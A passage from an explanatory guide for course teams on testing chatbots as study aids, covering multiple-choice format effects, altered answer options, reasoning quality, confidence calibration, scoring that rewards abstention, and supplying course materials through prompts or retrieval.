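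Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested a way to automate the marking:

1. Give the model the question without its options and let it answer freely.
2. Give a second model the question, the first model's response and the reference answer, which is the text of the keyed option.
3. Ask the second model only whether the response matches the reference answer.

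Chandak and colleagues first tried this on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions whose answers software can verify. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer the problems, then marked its answers in several ways and compared each set of marks with the verified results. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

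| Way of marking | Agreement with verified results |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, given the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, given the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A tiny model given the reference answer marked answers much better than a model almost 400 times its size that didn't have it. The low figure for ordinary multiple choice means that picking the right option was a poor guide to whether Qwen2.5-7B could answer the same question in writing. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but wrote a wrong answer. Judging each option separately gave a total of about 50%, close to the correct 52%, but often gave credit for questions the model had got wrong in writing.

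Most course questions have answers in words, which software can't verify. Chandak and colleagues therefore had people mark 800 responses by four leading models to questions from MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level science set GPQA-Diamond. Small Qwen3 models agreed with the human markers nearly as well as the markers agreed with each other, and larger DeepSeek and Llama models fell within the range of human agreement. Strong models that judged without a reference answer did worse, and over 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

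Changing the format also changed the ranking of 17 models. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. Those models are old, but a lecturer who chooses between two current chatbots by their multiple-choice scores could still pick the worse one for open questions. Marking free responses this way cost no more than running the multiple-choice test, because models wrote longer replies when they were given options.

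However, Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions because they made no sense without their options or had several correct answers. The remaining set leaned towards science and mathematics. A course team will have the same trouble with any question that begins "Which of the following". The team can rewrite some of these and leave out the rest, but it should then compare the two formats only on the questions it used in both.

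Suppose 40 of a course's 60 multiple-choice questions can be answered without seeing the options. A model gets 54 of the 60 right with options, including 38 of the 40, and 34 of the 40 right without them. On those 40 questions, its score drops 10 points, from 95% to 85%. Comparing the 85% with its 90% on all 60 questions would make the drop look like only 5 points. The sample is also small. If five answers went from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of 0.22, so chance could easily explain the drop.

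There are few enough answers for a person to mark. The marker should write down the acceptable answers beforehand and decide how to treat answers that depend on a convention. For example, heat in thermodynamics strictly means energy in transfer, so a model might write "energy" and add that heat isn't really a form of energy. Whether that answer deserves full marks depends on the course.

### How much the options help

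The gap remains large in medicine. *From Small to Large* (November 2026) tested 12 models on 2,576 medical exam questions, with and without answer options. Every model scored significantly lower without the options, by roughly 24 to 40 points. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest score on open answers, but it also dropped sharply. Some of the drop may be due to the questions, since "What is the best next step?" can have several defensible answers without options.

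*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found smaller gaps on questions about the news, averaging 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 for the older and smaller GPT-4o mini. But the average can hide large differences. GPT-5 lost 32 points on questions in Arabic.

Lucky guesses explain only part of this. If a model can produce the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, its multiple-choice score will be

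$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

A model that scores 80% without options would get 85% with four options if it guessed at random on the questions it couldn't answer. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* and found that nearly all of them gained more than such guessing would add. Models above roughly 50 billion parameters gained 30 to 40 percentage points. They marked the written answers using fixed rules, which may have widened the gap by rejecting some correct answers.

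Answer options can lead a model to the right answer even when its calculation is wrong. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes models that computed a wrong value and then selected the nearest option, sometimes after writing that their value wasn't listed. A student who asked the same question without options would have received the wrong number. Raman and colleagues found this pattern in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, so the models must usually have used the options in other ways, such as by elimination.

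Answer options can also lower a model's score. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed the options from puzzles about what characters in a story believe. Reasoning models did substantially better without them, apparently because their reasoning had gone into justifying the options instead of following the story. But with reasoning turned off, one of the same models, the small Qwen3-8B, fell from 55.7% to 51.0% when the options were removed. A course team therefore can't correct a model's multiple-choice score by subtracting a standard amount.

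If free-text answers to a question would be hard to mark, the team can use multiple choice but show the options only after the model has reasoned about the question. Raman and colleagues found that scores obtained this way were a good guide to free-text performance, but only if the model couldn't reason again once it saw the options. Reasoning models do reason again, so for them the team can match the model's written answer to an option by hand.

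### Replacing the correct option

The second test replaces the correct answer with "none of the other answers" and keeps the other options. In the example, the model can no longer connect heat, light and sound with the familiar word "energy", so it has to reject fuel, matter and electricity.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (*On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, IEEE Access, 2026) applied this change to two sets of questions and tested 16 models. One set was MMLU, with 13,346 usable questions. The other had 950 usable, unpublished questions at university-entrance level from UNED, a Spanish university. Both sets were available in English and Spanish. Accuracy fell by 10% to 93%, depending on the model.

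These are relative falls, so a drop from 60% to 54% counts as 10%. The scores themselves, from the preprint *None of the Others* (2025), are easier to interpret. These are the English results for five of the models:

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered | UNED, original | UNED, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
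| DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

The 70B version of DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest relative drops in accuracy, but o3-mini got more of the altered questions right. GPT-3.5 did far worse than random guessing, so it must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn in training that such options are rarely correct.

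*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) made the same change to 100 MedQA questions and had a clinician check each one. In one question, described in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025), a newborn has an inward-turning foot that usually corrects itself, and the original answer was "Reassurance". The clinician confirmed "none of the other answers" as correct for only 68 of the 100 questions.

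On those 68 questions, all six models did worse after the change. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The evidence that DeepSeek-R1's drop was more than chance is borderline. If six of its answers went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right, the exact McNemar test gives a *p*-value of 0.03, but if seven went from right to wrong and one went from wrong to right, the *p*-value is 0.07.

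### What a drop means

Sánchez Salido and colleagues see these drops as evidence that models partly recall associations between questions and answers instead of reasoning. In their preprint, the average fall was larger on the public MMLU questions (57%) than on the private UNED ones (50%), as expected if the models had memorised some of the public set. But the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty. Accuracy fell by half even on the private questions, so memorising the exact questions can't be the main explanation, though the models may still have relied on looser associations learned from other texts.

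The change may also spoil some questions. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, a question about the name for an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus", but if "none of the above" replaces it, the remaining option "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. The Stanford clinician's check suggests that such cases may be common in medicine, and automatically replacing the answers to thousands of questions is likely to spoil many of them.

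The altered questions may also be harder, for people as well as models. Tam and colleagues cite a study in which students' average score was 61.4% on ordinary questions and 41.8% when "none of the above" was the correct answer, a relative fall of 32%. In their own test of 28 models on MMLU, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, a relative fall of 28%. The students and the model answered different questions, so this doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 copes better than students. But the student results show that a fall of this size can happen without memorised exam questions.

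A model's habits in choosing answers also seem to affect its score. Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions with "none of the above" options. Its score when that option was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions stayed at about 63%, so the training can't have taught it much about the subjects. The training also made the model choose "none of the above" too readily, since its score fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when that option was wrong.

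*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes an explanation that fits most of these results. A model may choose the best available option without establishing that it is right or that the others are wrong. This approach is enough for an ordinary exam but fails when every specific answer listed is wrong.

A high score on altered questions can mislead as well. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, gave GPT-4o 300 school mathematics problems with "Something else" as the last option. It chose correctly 91.3% of the time when the answer was one of the listed numbers and 97.7% of the time when the answer was "Something else". In the second case, a model that miscalculates can still earn the mark, because its wrong number often isn't in the list and it then chooses "Something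 else". On 300 deduction problems where "Something else" was always correct, GPT-4o chose it 83.7% of the time, but its reasoning was right only 41.8% of the time.

A course team can get more out of the test with three precautions:

- The lecturer checks that no remaining option is defensible.
- In some other questions, "none of the other answers" replaces a wrong option, which shows whether the model overuses it.
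- The team compares each result with the model's free response to the same question.

If the model writes "energy" when given no options but chooses "electricity" from the altered list, it can produce the correct answer but fails to reject the wrong options. That failure matters little to a student who asks an open question. If the model can't write "energy" without options either, the original list was probably helping it.

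### Offering only wrong options

The third test removes the correct answer without replacing it. A student can run into this when an exam question contains a mistake, or when they have narrowed the choice to fuel and electricity and ask which one it is. A useful chatbot would reply that neither is correct.

In 2024, models did very badly on multiple-choice questions with no correct option. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models simple additions with two wrong answers, for example 0 + 0 with the options 1 and 4. A model passed if it objected or gave the right sum. GPT-4o answered every question correctly when the right sum was one of the options, but it passed on less than 1% of the questions with two wrong options, even after a warning that the answer might be missing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed on 99% with the same warning, but on almost none without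 it. A workshop version of the study, *When All Options Are Wrong*, reports an average fall of 55% and advises caution about using models in education.

The prompt in that test included an instruction to respond only with A or B, so models had to disobey it to pass. Few students would add such an instruction. Góral and colleagues found that models objected more often without it, and much more often when they could reason step by step. They also tested people, who showed a similar tendency to follow the instruction.

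Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from the options for 1,118 mathematics questions. They made it easier for models to object by telling them to abstain if no option was valid and warning that a wrong choice would lose points. To separate failure to abstain from ignorance of the mathematics, they also reported results for only the questions that a model had answered correctly in all three runs of the original version.

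| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Chose a wrong option on questions it had always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 27.6% |

Models did worse when the prompt mentioned the penalty but not the possibility that every option was wrong. Gemini 3.0 Flash then chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time, and GPT-5-mini 23.5%. Changing the size of the penalty had almost no effect. Students don't usually warn a chatbot that their question may be faulty, so these higher rates are probably closer to what they would experience.

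Mathematics may also be a favourable case, because a model can calculate the answer and notice that it is missing from the options. In a set of 340 questions from a range of subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option for 42.2% of the ones it had always answered correctly, even with the explicit instruction to abstain. Those questions had fewer options, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

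A course team can run this test on 20 or 30 questions, worded as a student would word them. The team should also include questions that still have the correct option, because otherwise a model that objected to every question would get full marks.

### Whether newer models do better

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, tested models up to Gemini 3.8 Flash with a method called answer pooling. They put the options from several questions on the same text or topic into one list and asked the model to match each question with its answer. If the question about heat, light and sound were grouped with "What flows through a wire?", "electricity" would be the right answer to the wire question and a wrong option for the other. This makes it harder to answer by ruling out implausible options.

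Gemini 3.8 Flash lost between 1 and 8 points on four text benchmarks when the question format changed. The much smaller and older Qwen2.5-7B lost 24 points on one of them, QuALITY, which asks questions about long passages. So the strongest model relied much less on eliminating wrong options than the weakest did.

Eltahir and colleagues also removed the correct answers from some of the QuALITY questions. When "none of these" was one of the options, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a different option for 10% of the questions without a correct answer, and Gemma 3 12B did so for 56%. But Gemini also chose "none of these" for 18% of the questions that did have a correct answer. In the pooled version, which allowed "none" in the instructions but didn't list it as an option, Gemini answered 17% of the unanswerable questions. That rate was 38% on graduate-level science questions and 54% on medical questions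 with images. The researchers turned thinking off where they could, so the models might do better at their usual settings.

The best models have become much better at rejecting wrong options since 2024, but they still fail often enough to mislead students. There is less evidence that the gap between multiple-choice and written answers has closed. In late 2026, models scored 24 to 40 points lower on medical questions when they had to write an answer instead of choosing one.

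### Keeping, repairing or replacing multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice tests are still useful despite these results. They are easy to mark, and two markers with the same key will give the same score. They also allow a comparison with students who took the test with options. If last year's class averaged 70% with options, a model's 70% without them isn't comparable. For students who use a chatbot to check an option they have chosen, a test with options is also closer to the real task than a free-response test.

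Multiple-choice scores are also a fair guide to which models are stronger. Across the four text benchmarks, model rankings by multiple choice and by answer pooling correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice results alongside answer matching because a model could learn to write vague answers that get past an automatic marker.

Balepur and colleagues (2025) accept that the multiple-choice format works for testing comprehension and checking objective facts. Their main objection is that choosing a good answer and producing one are separate skills, and most users need the second. They also cite education research showing that students can answer multiple-choice questions without fully understanding the material, and that such questions are hard to write for skills like analysis and evaluation.

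They propose two replacements. One is the short written answer described above. The other asks the model to choose an option and explain why it is right, so someone has to grade the explanation. For tests that keep the ordinary format, they recommend questions that models can't have seen, educators' rules for writing test questions, and scoring that discourages guessing.

They also recommend item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Benchmark developers can use it to remove poor questions and build harder tests. Course teams will find it more useful for spotting faulty questions. If the best students miss a question as often as the weakest, its answer key may be wrong, although a class of 40 gives only a rough indication. Keeping only the hardest questions would help to rank models,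 but the score would no longer show how well a model answers the questions that students bring.

A team with time for only one extra test should usually remove the answer options, because that comes closest to how most students will use the chatbot. If the chatbot scores much lower on written answers than on multiple choice, the team should use the lower score when it advises students who ask open questions.

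## Checking the reasons and the confidence behind correct answers

An ordinary exam score doesn't measure whether a chatbot gives students true reasons why an option is wrong, or whether it gives them some sign of when to doubt its answer. In October 2026, Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues examined both on the MIR, the exam Spain uses to allocate specialist training posts to medical graduates. They tested four open models of 8 to 27 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card, on 1,552 questions from eight years of the exam. They estimated that the three larger models would have placed between about 600th and 3,000th in the country, high enough to choose almost any specialty.

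### Why each wrong option is wrong

Doctors have published commentaries on many MIR questions, and some of these go through the wrong options one by one. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues used them to grade the models' reasons:

1. They took the 123 questions whose commentary covered at least two options, then dropped 15 on which the doctor disagreed with the answer key. That left 108.
2. Each model stated whether each option was the one to mark, gave a one-sentence clinical reason, and then gave its final answer.
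3. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, compared each reason with the doctor's. It labelled the reason "same" if it made the doctor's main point and "valid" if it made a different point that was correct and sufficient. It labelled the reason "wrong" if it was false, unsupported, irrelevant, too vague or in favour of the wrong verdict.
4. The researchers counted the correct answers in which the model had rejected at least one distractor for a "wrong" reason.

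In one question, an ex-smoker with chronic lung disease develops clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips. MedGemma-27B correctly chose lung cancer as the most likely cause, but it ruled out pulmonary fibrosis for a false reason, that fibrosis doesn't usually cause clubbing. Fibrosis is a classic cause. The doctor had ruled out the other conditions because they don't cause clubbing so suddenly. A student who remembered the model's reason might miss a later case of fibrosis.

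| Model | Correct answers, out of 108 | Share with an unsound reason | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 38% | 27–51% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79 | 19% | 12–29% |
| MedGemma-27B | 72 | 15% | 9–25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67 | 13% | 7–24% |

The figure for Gemma is based on about nine answers, so a few grading mistakes would change it noticeably. No doctor checked the judge's labels, and the judge made at least one clear mistake with a negatively worded option. The option said that heavy protein loss in the urine was unlikely in a patient with advanced diabetic kidney disease. The doctor correctly rejected it because such protein loss is likely, but the judge labelled this reason "wrong" for three of the four models. Negative wording is common in the MIR exam, where about a fifth of questions have stems such as "which of the following is false". The "wrong" label also covers vague reasons,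 which are less harmful to a student than false ones.

Asking for reasons also changed the answers. On the same 108 questions, Gemma's accuracy fell from 77% to 62%, and the other models lost 4 or 5 percentage points. The researchers turned off Qwen's thinking mode so that all four models answered directly. A model that reasons first might lose less accuracy. A course team should use the same prompt to measure accuracy and to collect reasons. Otherwise it may combine the accuracy of one set of answers with the explanations for another.

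### Stricter marking and stronger models

Two earlier studies included the models' reasons in the score. *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, from a workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, tested 21 models on GPQA and on 500 questions about Amazon's cloud services. The models had to say whether each option was right and explain why. Their scores fell by 10 to 45 percentage points when both the answer and the reasoning had to be right. Scoring the MIR results this way lowers Gemma's score by about 8 points and Qwen3-8B's by about 21.

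*CLR-Bench* (Dong, Hong and colleagues, 2024) tested 40 models, all now outdated, on 1,018 college-level questions in computer science and artificial intelligence. GPT-4 Turbo scored 63% for its answers alone and 39% when its rationales counted too. On the multiple-choice questions, its score fell from 82% to 52%.

The scoring rule that Dong and colleagues used doesn't fully support their conclusion that models tend to guess. A right answer with a partly right rationale earned half a mark, and so did a wrong answer with a right rationale. The 39% is therefore not the share of questions that GPT-4 Turbo answered correctly for the right reasons. A multiple-choice rationale also had to explain why each of the other options was wrong, so a model could lose marks for omissions even if everything it wrote was true.

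The closest check on frontier models comes from physics. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write numbered solutions to 79 very hard questions. Physicists looked for the first false step in most of the solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did so in all of them, although GPT-5.5 had written a third of the solutions itself. The lead author settled disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step:

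| Where the false step was | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In a line of reasoning that the model repaired or abandoned | 8 |
| In a side claim | 7 |
| In a calculation, without affecting the requested answer | 7 |
| In the argument for the answer itself | 2 |

In one of the last two, the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a particular resonance frequency. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. The frequency also falls, so the answer was correct even though the model's reasoning was about amplitude.

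The 16% is similar to the rates for the three larger MIR models, but the physics questions were much harder and the researchers were looking for a different kind of error. The count is also uncertain, because the physicists and the models agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79% of the time, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24. A student who is only checking a final answer can ignore these errors, but one who is learning from the solution could pick up a false side claim as easily as a false step in the main argument.

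Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, found a smaller gap between correct answers and correct reasoning on 60 graduate microeconomics problems. When asked for an explanation, 38 models gave the right answer 62% of the time and correct reasoning 58% of the time. The true gap may be even smaller, because Akimitsu counted the reasoning as wrong in the about 7% of replies that contained no explanation. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points in this study, so its effect on the MIR may have come from requiring a verdict on every option, or from the models' size.

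Some apparent model failures come from faults in the test. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026), experts audited 152 cases from three public physics benchmarks and attributed 148 to faulty questions or marking. Rule-based marking programs caused most of the errors on two benchmarks. On the third, whose marking included an LLM judge, experts attributed 18 of 22 cases to the questions, three to the marking and one to the tested model.

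For a course exam, the lecturer can check the model's reasons without using a model as judge. The lecturer writes one line on why each distractor is wrong, then reads the model's reasons for 30 or 40 questions it answered correctly. It helps to record false reasons and incomplete ones separately. If the team uses a model as judge, someone should read every reason it rejects and a sample of those it accepts.

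### Two ways to measure confidence

A model's confidence can be useful in two different ways. It may match how often the model is right, which is called calibration, or it may be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers usually measure the first with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to group size:

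$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

The second measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

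Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get seven right:

| Model | Confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10 | 7 |
| B | 99% | 6 | 6 |
| B | 85% | 4 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. But it has the same confidence in every answer, so its AUROC is 0.5 and a student can't tell which three answers to distrust. Model B is badly overconfident:

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |1.00 - 0.99| + 0.4 \times |0.25 - 0.85| \approx 0.25$$

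Its AUROC is much better. There are 7 × 3 = 21 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in 18 pairs and the same confidence in the other three. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 19.5/21, or 0.93. A student who learned that "85%" from this model is a warning sign could avoid all three errors by checking four answers.

The MIR models were more like model B. Their average confidence was 91% to 99%, while their accuracy was 62% to 76%, and their ECE ranged from 0.21 to 0.29. The AUROC was about 0.80 for the three larger models and 0.76 for the smallest. Their confidence therefore helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but a student who took it at face value would have trusted far too many answers.

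MedGemma, a version of Gemma trained further on medical material, shows why both measures are needed. On the MIR, its confidence was on average 4.7 points lower than Gemma's, which reduced its ECE by 0.026, but it was also 2.3 points less accurate. Its AUROC was practically the same, which means its confidence was lower in general but no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Confidence did not help identify unsound reasons. When a model answered correctly but rejected a distractor for a bad reason, its average confidence was between 0.4 points lower and 2 points higher than when all its reasons were sound. The confidence that models stated in words didn't distinguish the two groups either. This makes sense because a model can be rightly confident that the answer is lung cancer while rejecting fibrosis for a bad reason.

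Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities that the models assigned to the option numbers, but an ordinary chat window doesn't show those probabilities. A student could ask the chatbot how sure it is or ask the question again in a new chat, but Akimitsu's results suggest caution about both. Adding an irrelevant passage to the economics problems lowered accuracy by 12 points, yet the models rated those versions as easier on average and repeated their answers about as consistently as before. Akimitsu ran the models at a temperature of zero, which makes repeated answers more likely, so asking again may reveal more at a chatbot's normal settings.

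### When a blank is worth more than an answer

The MIR uses negative marking: a right answer earns three points, a wrong one loses one, and a blank scores zero. If a candidate has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth on average

$$3p - (1-p) = 4p - 1$$

The expected score from answering is positive when $p > 1/4$. In general, with a reward of $a$ for a right answer and a penalty of $b$ for a wrong one, it is positive when $p > b/(a+b)$.

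Suppose a model gets 150 of 200 questions right and 50 wrong. It scores 3 × 150 − 50 = 400 points. It could instead leave blank the 20 answers it is least sure of. Whether that helps depends on how many of the 20 are right:

| Right among the 20 | Points from answering them | Total with all 200 answered | Total with the 20 left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (40%) | +12 | 400 | 388 |
| 5 (25%) | 0 | 400 | 400 |
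| 3 (15%) | −8 | 400 | 408 |

A model that knew exactly which 50 answers were wrong could leave those blank and score 450.

The real models were close to the first row. To decide when a model should leave a question blank, Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues sorted its answers on the other seven exams into ten groups by confidence and calculated the accuracy of each group. Even in the least confident group, the models were right 29% to 47% of the time, which is above the break-even point, so under this rule every model should answer every question on every exam. In hindsight, leaving the least confident tenth of answers blank would have lowered the score in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and exam.

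The result is stronger evidence about the exam than about the models' self-knowledge. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, which is the accuracy at which answering and leaving a blank score the same on average. A model therefore gains from blanks only if it can find a group of questions on which it does worse than blind guessing. These would mostly be questions where something misleads the model, and it would have to notice that. The researchers applied the rule afterwards, without telling the models about the penalty. In the Miguel Hernández exams described earlier, the prompt explained the penalty, and the models still answered every question.

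### Do tests reward guessing?

Most tests of language models don't penalise wrong answers, so the break-even point is zero. Kalai and colleagues partly blame this incentive to guess for the hallucinations that remain after post-training. Developers use such scores to compare methods and choose which models to release, so they tend to favour models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit.

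Education studies also mark models wrong for saying they can't answer. In the statistics study *Beyond Accuracy*, seven questions from a high-school exam couldn't be answered because they relied on results from earlier questions, which the models hadn't seen. If a model replied that it lacked the information, the researchers recorded "no conclusion" and counted the answer as wrong in the accuracy score. They reported these replies separately, but the accuracy figures alone don't distinguish them from ordinary mistakes.

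Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in the question how much a mistake costs. If it should answer only when its chance of being right is above $t$, and a right answer earns one point, the penalty should be

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3 and 90% needs 9. (The preprint gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip.)

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. These results are for prompts that didn't mention scoring, and the shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty.

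| Model | Right, without safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It raised every model's score when the scoring deducted one point per error.

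*Incentives or Ontology* (2025) argues that better scoring can't solve the problem, because a language model can't detect when it lacks a basis for an answer and only learns to produce the phrase "I don't know" in certain contexts. This may be right about how models work, but the practical conclusion is too strong. Models do produce usable signals of when they may be wrong, since an AUROC of 0.80 is well above chance and the two-answer check caught many errors. These signals miss the errors that a model makes confidently and repeatedly, and no scoring rule can make a model abstain on those unless training also improves the signals.

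Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt doesn't stop models from answering too often either. On questions that were hard for them, all four frontier models scored below zero without the safeguard at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Rewarding abstention during training seems more promising. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

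In the MIR study, the penalty for wrong answers is too small to make a difference for these models, so adding negative marking to an exam won't necessarily reward a model for leaving a question blank when it is likely to be wrong. This supports Kalai and colleagues' case for choosing the threshold deliberately.

It is also unclear how much of the hallucination problem is due to scoring. Kalai and colleagues show that accuracy scores reward guessing, but they don't measure how much this has influenced developers. One of their examples suggests that developers can resist this incentive. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on the same factual questions. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

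### A scoring rule for a study aid

For a student who is revising, "I don't know" costs a few minutes with the textbook. A confident error can cost more, because the student may learn it and repeat it in the exam. Many chatbot replies fall between the two, offering an answer with a warning to check it. A course team could score all three kinds of reply as follows:

| Reply | If right | If wrong |
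|---|---|---|
| Answer stated plainly | +1 | −3 |
| Answer with a specific warning | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

If the model's chance of being right is $p$, a plain answer is worth $4p - 3$ on average and an answer with a warning is worth $p - 0.5$. The model therefore does best to abstain below 50%, answer with a warning between 50% and about 83%, and answer plainly above that. The numbers are a judgement, and a team can change them according to how many correct answers it would give up to spare a student one convincing error. For a nursing course that teaches drug doses, that might be nine or more.

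Suppose chatbot X answers 100 questions without a warning and gets 85 right. Chatbot Y answers 74 without a warning and gets 70 right, answers 16 with a warning and gets 10 right, and says "I don't know" to the other 10.

$$\text{X: } 85 - 3 \times 15 = 40 \qquad \text{Y: } 70 - 3 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 6 = 60$$

X is more accurate, at 85% against 80%, but Y is the better study aid under this rule. A chatbot that always abstained would score zero, so under the team's weights, students would be better off without the answers of a chatbot that scores below zero.

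The marker has to decide beforehand what counts as a warning. A specific doubt, such as "I'm not sure whether your course counts the endpoints", should count, but a standard notice under every reply that the chatbot can make mistakes shouldn't, because it gives the student no reason to check one answer rather than another.

Students rarely tell a chatbot how much a mistake would harm them, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so the main test should leave the scoring rule out of the prompt. The team can then repeat the test with a sentence that students might actually add, such as "If you aren't sure, say so and tell me what to check." If the score goes up, the team can advise students to use that sentence.

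If students will read the explanations, the team should also calculate a second score that counts correct answers with false reasons as wrong. X's score would fall from 40 to 20 if five of its 85 correct answers had false reasons.

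## Giving the model the course's own materials

Models get some course exam questions wrong because they lack the course's definitions. A course team can supply these by putting the relevant slides in the prompt, having software search the course documents for passages relevant to each question (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), or training an existing model further on the textbook (fine-tuning). The first two methods add course text to the prompt. Fine-tuning instead changes the model's weights, and the model then answers without the textbook in its prompt.

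### Putting the slides in the prompt

The student pastes or uploads a lecture's slides along with the question, and the text becomes part of the model's input. This greatly improved GPT-5.2's answers in the Hannover test, where the researchers always supplied the right slides. However, a student who is lost in the course may not know which lecture to use. Copying slides as text can also drop diagrams and formulas. If an upload is very long, the chatbot may search it for passages instead of reading all of it.

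Sometimes most of the improvement comes from a sentence in the prompt describing the course. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on five sentences from an English course for food science students. With a generic prompt, GPT-4o picked out 4 of 18 target terms. When the prompt described the course and asked for accurate terminology, it picked out 17. Adding passages from textbooks and lectures left GPT-4o at 17, and with three of four other ways of splitting and selecting the passages, it picked out only 15. Five sentences is a tiny test, but describing the course takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying before building a retrieval system.

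### How retrieval works and where it fails

A typical RAG system works like this:

1. Software extracts the text of the course documents and splits it into passages.
2. It converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. When a student asks a question, the software converts that too and picks the closest passages. Many systems also match exact words.
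4. The software adds the best few passages to the prompt, usually with an instruction to answer from them and cite them.
5. The model writes the answer.

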